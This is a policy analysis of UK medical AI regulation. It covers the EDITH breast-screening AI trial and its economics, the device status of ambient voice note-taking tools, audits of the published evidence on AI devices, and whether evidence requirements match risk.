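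Each centre runs all three arms with one AI product, which the researchers allocate at random. Comparing arms within a centre removes the effect of differences between centres, such as staff skill. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the competing products on the trial's stored mammograms to find out which works best with each make of X-ray machine. They will break down the results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status.

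Women whose mammograms AI cannot read, such as some women with implants, receive standard double reading but stay in their assigned trial arm. This may slightly dilute the measured effect of AI, but it better reflects what would happen if the NHS used the software for everyone.

### What EDITH will measure, and when

The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. Based on the Swedish results, the researchers consider one more cancer found per 1,000 women a worthwhile gain. Across the UK, that would mean about 2,100 more cancers found a year. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000, a limit agreed with patient representatives. Every woman whose cancer is found at screening has first been recalled, so an arm with exactly those results would find one cancer for every two extra recalls, which would be a good return by the standards of screening.

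The trial has to be very large because the differences are small. For two groups of *n* women, the margin of error for the difference between two rates is roughly:

margin of error = 1.96 × √[(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

Suppose standard reading finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women and AI-assisted reading finds 9. With 220,000 women in each arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.5 per 1,000, so the researchers could distinguish a gain of one from no gain. With a tenth as many women, the margin would be 1.7, too wide to do so. These figures ignore the grouping of women by clinic day, which widens the margin a little. The test in the register is stricter, because any difference smaller than one per 1,000 counts as no meaningful difference. Taken literally, this means an AI arm would have to find about 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 to pass with confidence.

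Interval cancers are a secondary outcome, and even this trial may not show whether AI reduces them. If 3 women per 1,000 develop one in the three years after standard screening, a 12% fall would be 0.36 per 1,000. The margin of error would be about 0.31 per 1,000, so the trial would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a true fall of that size.

The results will also take years. In February 2025 the plan was to test five AI platforms from April, according to BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. Recruitment began at Cambridge in November 2026 with four AI companies, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). In the register, last edited a year earlier, the first women were due to join in May 2026, recruitment was due to end in November 2028 and the study was due to finish in July 2029. CNA reports that recruitment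 will take three years, so it would end in late 2029.

The researchers will do the main analysis before they have counted the interval cancers. They cannot do the final analysis until every woman has had another round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, which will be at the end of 2031 at the earliest.

### The economic model and what drives it

Hill and Roadevin estimated the costs and benefits of AI in the UK programme before results from EDITH were available. They simulated women from their first invitation at 50 until death, and compared current reading with three uses of AI, none of which was triage.

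| Who reads the mammogram | Lifetime cost per woman invited, compared with now | QALYs gained per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans (current practice) | – | – | 1,545 |
| One human and AI | £31 less | 0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two humans and AI | £73 more | 0.00023 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 0.00009 | 1,535 |

The health gains are tiny when averaged over everyone invited. Using one human reader and AI gains 0.00019 QALYs per woman, or about an hour and 40 minutes of full health. Adding AI to two human readers gains slightly more, but costs over £317,000 per QALY, which is far too expensive by NICE's usual standards.

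The savings come mainly from staff time. Hill and Roadevin put the cost of a human read at £25.11, while the AI costs £5.91 per screen, made up of a £2.02 licence fee and £3.89 for computing, governance and oversight. These savings explain why AI alone has a 100% probability of being the best value at £20,000 per QALY, even though it is uncertain whether AI alone improves health. Its estimated effect ranges from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094. At £20,000 per QALY, that loss would be worth about £15 per woman, much less than the £160 saved. The UK NSC considers harm to the women screened, so it might reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same numbers.

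The licence fee came from a different product, but doubling the cost of the AI did not change which option was best. The accuracy figures, which matter more, come from ScreenTrustCAD, a study of another AI product in Sweden, where women are screened every two years. Hill and Roadevin applied the relative changes in accuracy to British figures for women of each age and breast density. They also assumed that AI would not affect attendance and that its accuracy would stay the same after updates.

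The model's most important assumption is that AI changes when breast cancers are found but not how many women are diagnosed, which is 8,941 of every 100,000 whichever method the NHS uses. Hill and Roadevin acknowledge that AI might instead increase overdiagnosis by finding more harmless cancers. Because the average gain is less than two hours of full health, a modest amount of unnecessary treatment could cancel it, though the AI option might still save money.

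For people first invited in one year, the model estimates that AI alone would save about £26 million, compared with £199 million spent on the programme in 2024/25. Using one human reader with AI, which is much closer to what EDITH is testing, would save about £5 million.

### Whether the Swedish result is enough to begin

There is a serious case for starting now. MASAI was a large randomised trial in a programme much like the British one, and better evidence than most AI products in the NHS have. In the trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers with less work and no increase in false alarms. If the gain in detection is real and useful, waiting means that some British women will learn of their cancers later than they could have. The workforce argument is weaker than it looks. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more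 radiologists. A national rollout would not meet that need either, since hospitals would first have to install the software and train their staff.

The main reason for a British trial is that the Swedish one tested a particular product, with Swedish readers and machines, in women who are screened every two years. The UK screens women every three years, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow, so finding it early could benefit patients more. British readers may also respond differently to an AI score. Four companies want to supply the NHS, and results for the product tested in Sweden are weak evidence of how often the others would raise a false alarm.

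A national rollout would also make the question about overdiagnosis harder to answer, because few centres would remain without AI for comparison, as happened in the e-Stroke study.

On balance, the Swedish result justifies using AI to screen British women, but only within a trial. EDITH does this on a large scale, with two-thirds of its participants, about 440,000 women, in arms that use AI. The trial costs about £17 per participant. It started 19 months later than planned, and that delay is harder to defend than the trial itself.

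Zhang reports that the NHS will change its screening process only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice. When EDITH's first results arrive, probably in 2029 or 2030, the committee will have British figures for detection and recall but only Swedish ones for interval cancers. It will have to decide whether this evidence is enough or wait at least another two years for British figures on interval cancers.

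## AI note-taking tools and the edge of device law

AI note-taking tools have spread through hospitals and GP practices much faster than AI for reading mammograms, on which there is still no national decision after years of review. These tools, known as *ambient voice technology*, listen to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the record of it. In July 2026 the MHRA made clear that many of them are not medical devices, so their safety depends mainly on the supplier, the hospital's own checks and the clinician who reads the draft.

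### From conversation to medical record

The clinician starts the tool on a computer or phone and talks to the patient as usual. The tool records the conversation, converts it to text and may label each speaker. A large language model then turns the transcript into a note or letter, often using a template the clinician has set up. The clinician corrects the draft and approves it for the patient's record. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that the draft is not a direct record of the encounter, because the software has converted the information several times.

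Errors can enter at every step. Microphones can cut out or run out of battery. Some tools compress the recording by discarding sound the software treats as inessential, which worries some experts, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. Speech recognition can struggle with strong accents, speech disorders, medical terms and several people talking at once.

The language model can also make mistakes even when the transcript is perfect. Suppose a patient with chest pain says, "My sister had a clot on her lung, and I was afraid it was that." The note might leave this out, or record that the patient has had a clot. It might also add that the patient is not breathless, although nobody asked. Clinicians in a large London study reported real examples. One draft said "mother" instead of "father", and one clinician complained that the tool would "just pluck a number" for how often a child had vomited.

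The clinician can correct any of these errors but has to notice them first. Omissions are harder to notice than invented symptoms because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

### Where the MHRA drew the line

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which applies in Great Britain, uses the ordinary test of intended purpose. A tool is a device if its maker intends it to contribute a medical judgement of its own. It stays outside device law if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters or suggest clinical codes (the standard labels for conditions and treatments) for a clinician to review. Use by doctors or the inclusion of a language model does not by itself make a product a device.

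| | Not a medical device | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Condenses what the clinician and patient said | Offers "insights" that include possible diagnoses or treatments |
| Codes | Matches codes to conditions that someone named | Deduces a condition that nobody named |
| Report or letter | Adds existing facts from the patient's record | Analyses test results and recommends a diagnosis |
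| Orders | Lists items for the clinician to confirm | Decides which tests to order and orders them without asking |
| Marketing | Claims to save administrative work | Claims to guide diagnosis and improve patients' outcomes |

(The entry on deduced conditions is an inference from the MHRA's reasoning. The other entries in the right-hand column are based on its own examples.)

The last row means that two tools with identical functions can have a different legal status. The Royal College of Physicians raises this, among other objections, in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The MHRA's rule has some logic, because a doctor who reads that a summary "guides diagnosis" may rely on it more heavily, but modest marketing does not make a summary more accurate.

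A disclaimer does not keep a tool outside device law if the sales material advertises diagnostic features. An accidental suggestion of a diagnosis does not by itself turn a note-taking tool into a device, but the maker should design the product to prevent such suggestions. This matters for tools that let clinicians type their own instructions, which can produce output the maker never intended.

A tool that is a medical device may still be in Class I, but one meant to guide treatment by estimating the probability that a patient has a disease may be in Class IIa.

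MHRA guidance leaves it unclear whether a tool that saves unreviewed notes but does nothing else is a device. In all the MHRA's examples of non-devices, a clinician reviews the output, while its example of an autonomous tool saves notes without review and also orders tests.

### NHS England's rules and its supplier register

NHS England published its first guidance on AI note-taking tools in April 2025. It told organisations to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 hazard assessment, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). That summer it warned trusts against adopting "non-compliant" products, the trade journal HSJ (2026) reported. Every tool had to be at least a Class I device, and tools that generated diagnoses or management plans had to be Class IIa. NHS England therefore required device registration for simple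 note-taking tools that the MHRA now says are not devices.

NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) applied the same demand to a national register of suppliers, making Class I status and a current DTAC assessment conditions of entry. The register opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, while more than 100 were thought to be operating, according to Patient Safety Learning. By October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30.

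Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks", which presumably means confirming that all the paperwork is there, and does not endorse any supplier. The register saves hospitals some work because they can read the evidence each supplier has submitted, but a supplier's presence on it does not mean that NHS England has found its tool's notes accurate.

The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, also dated 29 July 2026, calls for MHRA registration only where it applies. The clinical safety standards still apply to every tool, whether or not it is a device. Suppliers on the register must also add safeguards against misuse and provide evidence of real-world benefit in the type of NHS setting where they want to sell.

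Hospitals have to assess the effect on data protection, train staff, audit the notes and make sure users approve every output before anyone acts on it. They should also check that the tool works for people with different accents. Suppliers must still follow the rules during a pilot, which can last no more than four months. Patients do not have to give explicit consent when a clinician uses the tool for their care, but organisations must be open about using it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

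Makers of Class I devices assess their own products, so dropping the Class I requirement removed no independent assessment before sale. The change matters more after sale, because device makers have a legal duty to monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and makers of other software do not. Staff can still report mistakes through the NHS incident system, but if the same fault causes one bad note in each of 50 hospitals, each hospital may miss the pattern.

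The Royal College of Physicians argues that clinicians and trusts will now bear more of the responsibility for harm. NHS England's guidance gives this some support, as it warns NHS organisations that they may be liable for claims and advises them to set out the supplier's responsibilities in the contract. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, tells boards that contracts should let them monitor performance, including when the supplier updates its AI model.

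Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, says clearer guidance will speed up the use of "lower risk tools" that reduce paperwork, according to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*. Whether these tools are low-risk depends on how often they make important mistakes and how often clinicians catch those mistakes.

### The London study

The largest NHS study comes from GOSH DRIVE, the innovation unit of Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the unit's tests of one TORTUS product, first with actors, then in a small pilot and finally across London. The main study ran from May 2024 to April 2025 and covered 17,452 patient encounters with the tool, including some in an A&E department and the ambulance service. At five sites, observers timed clinicians'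 tasks in about ten appointments without the tool and then about ten with it.

| | Simulation | Small pilot | Main study, observed sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 8 | 11 | 104 |
| Share of appointment spent on direct care | – | 71% to 80% | 70.0% to 86.5% |
| Length of appointment | 26% shorter | Unchanged, about 20 minutes | 18.4 to 16.9 minutes |
| Quality of notes | Rated good or very good: 43% to 100% | No consistent improvement | Not scored |

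"Direct care" means talking to, listening to or examining the patient without doing anything else. A doctor who types while listening is not giving direct care under this definition, so a tool that does the typing will almost certainly improve the figure. This is still a benefit, since patients generally prefer a doctor who looks at them, but patients' overall satisfaction was high with and without the tool and did not differ significantly.

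NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* presents the result as a 23.5% increase in "direct patient interaction time". That is really the increase in direct care as a *share* of the appointment. Appointments also became shorter, so the number of minutes rose less:

- without the tool: 70.0% of 18.4 minutes ≈ 12.9 minutes
- with the tool: 86.5% of 16.9 minutes ≈ 14.6 minutes

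The gain was therefore about 1.7 minutes, or 13%. (This is approximate because it multiplies medians.)

The study was not randomised. Every clinician worked without the tool first, and the clinicians and observers knew when it was in use. One member of the evaluation team was also NHS England's national clinical lead for AI. But the effect on typing is large and easy to explain, so it is probably real. The evidence for shorter appointments is weaker. The average reduction per clinician was 5.9% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 9.6%), and there was no reduction in the small pilot.

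The timings also left out work done after the patient had gone, when a clinician might correct the draft. Survey answers suggest that this extra work did not cancel the benefit. Among 122 clinicians who completed surveys before and after, satisfaction with the time needed to review and edit notes rose significantly. However, some clinicians commented that editing used up the time they had saved, especially for letters and complex cases.

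In A&E, the tool saved staff about six of the 12 minutes they spent on each piece of documentation, or 47 minutes a shift. Economists estimated that this made room for one more patient per shift, an increase of 13.4%. They projected that if all A&E doctors in England used the tool, it would create capacity worth £658 million and save £176 million in documentation time.

These sums should not be added together, because that would count the same minutes twice. They also rely on the assumption that doctors can use 80% of the saved time to see more patients. Doctors with spare time can't see more patients if every cubicle is full of people waiting for a bed.

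### What the national evaluation will and will not measure

The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding an independent evaluation of several products. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) summarises its first phase, which reviewed published research and mapped the market. Studies consistently found that clinicians spent less time writing notes. Few examined whether the saved time led to more appointments, better care or less burnout, and researchers measured the time savings in different ways.

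*Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for the second phase, which covers four trusts. Two use the tools in A&E and hospital outpatient clinics, and two use them in mental health outpatient clinics. The main outcome is documentation time, which the researchers will measure from time stamps in patients' electronic records. They can't randomise who uses the tools, so they will compare results before and after adoption and, where possible, with results from clinics that don't use the tools. They will also interview up to 36 staff.

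The economists will test a range of assumptions about how much of the saved time goes to extra consultations, from none to all. This should be much more useful to a hospital than a national figure based on one assumption. The researchers planned to collect data from August 2026 to January 2027 and publish the results in February 2027.

The researchers will not check notes for errors, but they will ask trusts for any analysis of their own. The evaluation also excludes GP practices and patients. In February, Shand and Morris said the next stage would examine patients' experience, but the later plan leaves patients out on the grounds that recruiting too few would be worse than recruiting none. Trusts can take part only if their product is on the register and registered with the MHRA, so the results may be less informative about tools that enter the market under the looser rules.

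### How far the tools have already spread

There seems to be no published national count of users. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of GPs from July 2026, notes that little is known about how widely general practice has adopted the tools. Reports from individual trusts give some idea of the scale in hospitals:

- Barts Health in London tested a tool with 250 staff and plans to expand its use, according to HTN's *Barts Health plans to invest in AVT at scale*.
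- The Royal Devon trust had used the technology in more than 2,500 outpatient consultations before starting a pilot in A&E, according to NIHR HRC Network's *AI voice technology pilot in emergency departments*.
- Oxford University Hospitals, or OUH, tried four products in inpatient and outpatient settings.

More than half of the clinicians in the Barts pilot reported saving at least five minutes per appointment. Appointments in the London study shortened by only 1.5 minutes, though the Barts clinicians may have been including work after the patient left. NHS England claims savings of up to two or three minutes per consultation, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026).

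In its planning framework, NHS England already directs organisations to deploy the tools "at pace". Its new support programme will begin with outpatient clinics. As with e-Stroke, many hospitals will have chosen a product before the evaluation results are published.

### Whether clinicians catch the mistakes

The argument for treating these tools as low-risk is that a clinician reviews each draft. The clinician took part in the conversation minutes earlier and can compare the draft with what was said. A radiologist checking whether software missed a cancer has no such advantage. Clinicians working without AI also forget things, especially if they write up several patients at the end of a clinic, so it is fairer to compare AI drafts with ordinary notes than with perfect ones. In the London study, clinicians were about as satisfied with the accuracy and completeness of their notes with the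 tool as without it.

But satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because a clinician who misses an error will be satisfied with the note. Clinicians may also check notes less carefully as they come to trust the tool. One clinician in the study had stopped taking manual notes by the end of the second clinic, which left memory as the only independent check on the draft. Careful checking also takes time, so a hospital that counts on large time savings is relying partly on quick reviews.

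An Australian hospital trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found that clinicians accepted 58% of drafts without changes, but it also found some invented or incorrect content. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether most drafts were good or some clinicians hardly read them.

Great Ormond Street tried scoring the quality of notes in its small pilot, but reviewers' scores for the same document agreed very poorly, and the team worried that reviewers could recognise AI-written text. It therefore dropped the scoring from the main study.

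A direct test would compare a recording with both the draft and the approved note, then count how many of the draft's important errors the clinician had corrected. None of these NHS studies reports that figure. The real rates are unknown, but suppose, as an illustration, that a trust uses the tool in 500,000 appointments a year and one draft in 50 contains an important error. Each year, 1,000 errors would reach patients' records if clinicians caught 90% of them, and 5,000 would if they caught half.

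Many of those errors would be harmless, but the dangerous ones might not be discovered until a doctor who was not in the room relied on the record months later. Hospitals could estimate the error rate themselves, since NHS England already tells them to audit their notes. They would need to keep a sample of recordings long enough to compare them with the notes, and tell patients they were doing so.

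## Why evidence requirements differ between products, and whether they should

A hospital can start using an AI note-taking tool before anyone has counted the mistakes in its notes, while for AI that reads mammograms, the NHS is waiting for a trial of almost 700,000 women. The *evidence threshold*, meaning the amount and kind of proof that a body demands before it allows a tool to be used, is much higher for the mammogram AI. Some difference is sensible, since most errors in a clinic letter do less harm than a missed cancer.

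Critics object to differences in evidence requirements that have little to do with harm. Two tools that could injure patients in similar ways may face very different ones because of how their makers describe them, which public body is responsible, or when they went on sale. Critics also say the lowest thresholds are too low for any product. The two complaints need separate answers, because ministers could make the thresholds consistent by making them all equally weak.

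### Five tools compared

| Tool | Legal class | Outside review before sale | Study required before ordinary NHS use | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-screening reader | IIa or IIb | Yes | A large study that follows women through UK screening | Ministers and the NHS, on the UK NSC's advice |
| Chest X-ray tool | IIa or IIb | Yes | None beyond the maker's clinical evaluation, though NICE advises use only in research | The trust or its imaging network |
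| Stroke-imaging tool | Probably IIa | Yes | None beyond the clinical evaluation, though NICE wants more research | The trust |
| Skin-lesion tool | Probably IIa | Yes | None beyond the clinical evaluation, though NICE attaches a plan for further evidence to its support for DERM | The trust |
| Note-taking tool | None, or I | No | None, though suppliers on the national register must provide evidence of real-world benefit | The trust or GP practice |

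(The classes for the stroke and skin tools follow from the British rule on software that "allows direct diagnosis". Particular products may have a higher class under European rules.)

*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a study of how openly companies describe medical AI, lists 14 Class IIb products on the European market. They include Transpara and Vara, which read mammograms, and Annalise, which reads chest X-rays. Annalise's maker says that six NHS imaging networks made it their preferred provider. A mammogram reader and a chest X-ray tool can therefore have the same class and the same kind of outside review. But the NHS has not approved AI mammogram readers for routine screening, while by July 2026, 64 trusts were using chest-imaging AI paid for by a national fund.

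An approved body can refuse to certify any of the first four tools, and the MHRA can act against a company that breaks device law. Neither decides whether the NHS should use the product. Once the tools are certified, only the mammogram reader needs a national decision. NICE has published verdicts on the other three diagnostic uses, but a trust can legally ignore them.

### Where the differences come from

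Each body considers risk, but they measure it differently. Under device law, risk depends mostly on how directly the software contributes to a diagnosis. NICE also considers how severe the disease is, and asks for more economic evidence if the product is expensive. The UK NSC looks at the harm that screening might do to healthy people, and a trust multiplies its own estimates of the severity and likelihood of harm. One body can therefore rate a tool as medium risk and another rate it as high risk without either being wrong.

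The maker's wording matters most for note-taking tools, where advertising alone can determine whether a product is a medical device. Makers choose the wording themselves, and they spend less when they make modest claims.

The evidence a product needs can depend more on which body is responsible for it than on what the software does. NICE covers software that looks for cancer on chest X-rays, and its guidance is usually advisory. Software that does the same on mammograms comes under the UK NSC, which advises on whole programmes and expects evidence from UK screening. If the NHS wanted to use lung-cancer software in a screening programme, the UK NSC would presumably advise on that too, although the code and the disease would be the same as in an ordinary clinic.

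Local choice adds further variation. In the chest-imaging purchases, networks gave quality between 40% and 80% of the marks and price between 20% and 50%. For example, one bid might score 80 out of 100 for quality and 50 for price, while a rival scores 65 and 90. The first bid would win by 74 to 70 in a network that gives quality 80% of the marks and price 20%, but lose by 65 to 77.5 in a network that splits the marks evenly. Good evidence therefore counts for less in the second network.

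The threshold can change over time, even for a single product. Until July 2026, NHS England wanted simple note-taking tools to be registered as Class I devices. By February 2023, 82 of 107 hospitals already had stroke software, but NICE did not publish its guidance on it until January 2024. The EU's current device rules took effect in May 2021. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* reports that CAD4TB, which looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, entered the market in October 2014, and Annalise in October 2020. Both arrived before those rules applied, whereas a rival launched in 2022 had to meet them from the start.

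NICE gave conditional support to DERM, a skin-lesion tool, but recommended only further research for chest X-ray software. These verdicts alone do not prove that NICE applies different thresholds, because it could have applied the same standard to both and found better evidence for DERM. The last two columns of the table are stronger evidence of inconsistency, because the requirements they list apply before anyone looks at a particular product's results.

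### How much evidence companies have published

If the evidence requirements before sale were high, most products on the market would have good published studies, and several research teams have checked whether they do. In the newest audit, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for trials and papers on AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 5 December 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

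In Europe, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 CE-marked radiology products (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2025). They were updating a 2021 audit of 100 products by van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. Van Leeuwen is the senior author of the newer study (AuntMinnieEurope, *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI*), and both teams graded papers on the same kind of scale, so the two studies are reasonably comparable. A smaller 2023 review, *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, covered 21 products.

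| Audit | Products | What the researchers looked for | Products that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US devices, to December 2025 (AuntMinnie) | About 1,360 | A registered prospective trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| The same devices | About 1,360 | A test of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions | 3 (0.2%) |
| European radiology products, to March 2023 (Antonissen and colleagues) | 173 | Any peer-reviewed paper | 66% |
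| European radiology products, 2020 (van Leeuwen and colleagues) | 100 | Any peer-reviewed paper | 36% |
| Fracture detection, 2023 | 21 | An independent peer-reviewed paper | 7 (33%) |

The 66% and 2.5% figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. A test on stored scans counts as a peer-reviewed paper but not as a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start. Only three of the 1,059 American radiology devices had a registered trial, a smaller share than in any other major specialty.

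In Europe, the share of products with a published paper nearly doubled between 2020 and 2023. The market also grew, so the number of products with no published evidence fell only slightly, from 64 to about 59.

Both European audits graded papers on a six-level scale. Levels 1 and 2 cover technical performance and accuracy, levels 3 to 5 cover doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, and level 6 covers costs and benefits to society. Antonissen and colleagues found that research was still concentrated on the lower levels. Companies can do this research with stored scans, and device law often requires nothing more.

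The fracture review found somewhat better evidence, mainly at level 3, where researchers compare doctors' diagnoses with and without the software. But it found no study showing that patients recovered faster, that they returned to hospital less often, or that the products saved money. Eight of the 18 independent papers were about products from one company, Gleamer.

A May 2026 review found the same gap in AI for lung nodules. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* reports that CE-marked products could generally detect and measure standard nodules but lacked high-level clinical evidence. According to the review, this makes it harder to include AI in guidelines and to persuade health systems to pay for it.

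These audits are a fair guide to products on sale in Britain, where more than 90% of registered devices carry the CE mark. The American figures are less directly relevant. The FDA cleared 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices through a streamlined route that lets a company rely on its product's similarity to one already on sale, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025 alone, nearly ten times as many as the MIT team could link to any registered trial.

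Hospitals cannot assess results that a manufacturer has not published, even if the results are strong and the manufacturer's approved body has read them in the technical file. The commission has recommended public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. That would help buyers spot dangerous products, but not safe ones that do nothing for patients.

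The European audit also stopped at March 2023, so it missed newer work such as the LungIMPACT and MASAI trials. There seems to be no similar audit of the AI tools that NHS organisations use.

### What respondents told the commission

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked for evidence between 19 December 2025 and 2 February 2026 and received 761 responses. Of these, 511 came from individuals and 238 from organisations, and the rest did not say which they were (MHRA, 2026). Respondents could skip any question.

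Overall, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient for safety and performance, and 61% found the clinical evidence requirements insufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*. Respondents were more divided over whether regulation was too loose or too restrictive.

| Group | Somewhat or too loose | Somewhat or too restrictive |
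|---|---|---|
| Patients and the public | 77% | – |
| Healthcare professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Healthcare providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | – | 65% |

(The MHRA's text does not give the two missing figures.)

Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent the public, the NHS or the industry as a whole. People who worry about AI, and companies whose products had been delayed, had more reason to reply than people with no strong view.

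The mix of groups has a limited effect on these results. On transparency, 83% of patient and public respondents thought the framework insufficient, as did 66% of professionals, 64% of providers and 54% of industry respondents. The overall figure was 71%, and it would have been 67% if the four groups had counted equally. On safety, at least 58% of every group thought the framework insufficient, so no reweighting of these groups would remove the majority. Reweighting cannot correct for self-selection within each group.

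"Insufficient" is also ambiguous, so the 61% should not be read as support for more trials. At least 57% of industry respondents thought the evidence requirements were insufficient, and 65% thought the framework was restrictive. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% held both views. A company could hold both if it found the requirements vague and repetitive, and so spent heavily on paperwork that did not settle whether its product works.

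The providers' answers are interesting because hospitals carry out the local checks and deal with the consequences of a bad product. More providers found the framework restrictive than loose, though neither view had a majority.

A survey with a better sample supports part of what the public respondents said. In December 2025, Ipsos surveyed 2,214 UK adults from a randomly recruited panel for the Health Foundation. They put patient safety, accountability and explanations they could understand ahead of speed or economic benefit. They were most comfortable with AI in administrative work and least comfortable with AI that decides which patients come first.

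The Health Foundation and Ipsos also held workshops on regulation with 75 people in England and Wales. Given time to consider real examples, the participants favoured closer scrutiny of high-risk tools and quicker routes for low-risk ones. People can therefore think regulation is too loose overall and still want it to vary between products.

### The case for matching proof to risk

Most defenders of the present variation argue that expensive studies should be required only where a mistake would do serious harm. Studies also take time, and if a tool works, patients miss out on the benefit while they wait. techUK, the industry's trade association, proposes "a low-risk fast track and a higher-risk full route". The National Commission's main conclusion was that regulation should become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide", according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s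 recommendations mean for you* (2026).

A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that nobody uses the tool while a trial is under way, that the trial gives the right answer and that its cost is small. Waiting is then worthwhile if:

p × H × Y > (1 − p) × B × T

Here *p* is the chance that the tool does more harm than good, and *H* is the yearly harm if it does. *Y* is the number of years before someone would notice the harm and stop using the tool. *B* is the yearly benefit if the tool works, and *T* is the length of the trial in years.

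Suppose a tool has a one in five chance of being harmful, and a harmful tool would do three times as much harm each year as a safe one would do good. A three-year trial is then worth waiting for only if the harm would otherwise go unnoticed for more than four years, while for a three-month check the threshold is four months.

The case for strong proof therefore depends as much on how long a harm stays hidden as on how severe it is. Staff will soon notice if software rejects half of a hospital's scans, but nobody can identify which women had unnecessary treatment because of software that reads mammograms. The length of the trial also matters, so a quick accuracy test is easy to justify even for a tool of modest risk.

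The calculation also weakens the case for light evidence requirements in hospitals that monitor their tools badly. A trust that cannot link scans to later diagnoses may take years to discover that its software misses cancers, and many trusts in the chest-imaging programme could not make that link.

Das-Gupta and Begley (2026), in *Aligning vision and reality*, propose making evidence requirements proportionate by sorting AI products into tiers, each with its own requirements, modelled on NICE's Evidence Standards Framework. They lead Health Innovation Network South London, which helps the NHS to adopt new technology. Tiers would make expectations clearer for companies, but NICE's own tiers would place all four diagnostic tools in the table in tier C, because they all inform decisions about care. A tiered system for AI would need finer divisions to set different requirements for a national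 screening programme and a single skin clinic.

### Which differences follow risk

The strict threshold for AI that reads mammograms is well justified. Each year the UK screens about 2.1 million women who feel well, so even a small increase in false alarms or unnecessary treatment affects thousands of people, and some of that harm takes years to appear. The EDITH trial also reduces the usual drawback of waiting for evidence, because two-thirds of its participants are in arms that use AI.

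The contrast with chest X-rays is harder to defend, because a service that reads chest X-rays requested by GPs faces much the same problem with false alarms as a screening programme. A common reason for demanding more evidence for screening software is that most of the people it examines have no disease. In LungIMPACT, only about six patients had lung cancer for every 1,000 X-rays, and fewer than ten in every 1,000 screening mammograms show signs of breast cancer. At the LungIMPACT rate, only about one in 19 lung-cancer alerts from a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be correct.

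One remaining difference is that a screening service approaches people who had no complaint, so it has a stronger duty not to leave them worse off. A patient with a cough has asked for help, and the X-ray may find another illness that needs treatment. This difference supports a somewhat higher evidence threshold for AI that reads mammograms, but it does not justify installing chest X-ray AI in dozens of trusts before the main trial had reported, especially as a missed lung cancer can be fatal.

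Stroke doctors have to act within minutes, which leaves less time to catch a software mistake and favours requiring stronger evidence before a tool is adopted. But a patient who misses a clot removal may be disabled for life, so delay in adopting a useful tool also does serious harm. Reasonable people could set the evidence threshold for stroke tools higher or lower than the one for chest X-ray tools. Neither argument decided what happened in practice, because hospitals had bought most of the software before NICE gave its view.

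Another weakness is that the binding device rules largely ignore how dangerous a disease is, so software for melanoma can share a risk class with software for eczema. NICE adjusts for severity, but its advice on skin-lesion tools is optional.

Note-taking tools deserve a lower threshold than any of these, since a clinician who was in the room reviews each draft. But nobody has established how low their risk is, because the large NHS studies did not count uncorrected errors. A hospital could count them in a sample of its own notes within months. A three-year trial of note-taking software would be disproportionate, but by the reasoning above, a check this short is worth doing before a trust extends the tool to all its clinics.

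Differences that come only from wording, timing or a network's scoring formula have almost no basis in risk. Some are hard to avoid, because rules have to change on some date and local panels will sometimes disagree. The influence of the maker's wording is more of a policy choice, and ministers could reduce it by giving more weight to what a product does and how people are likely to use it.

### Repeated demands

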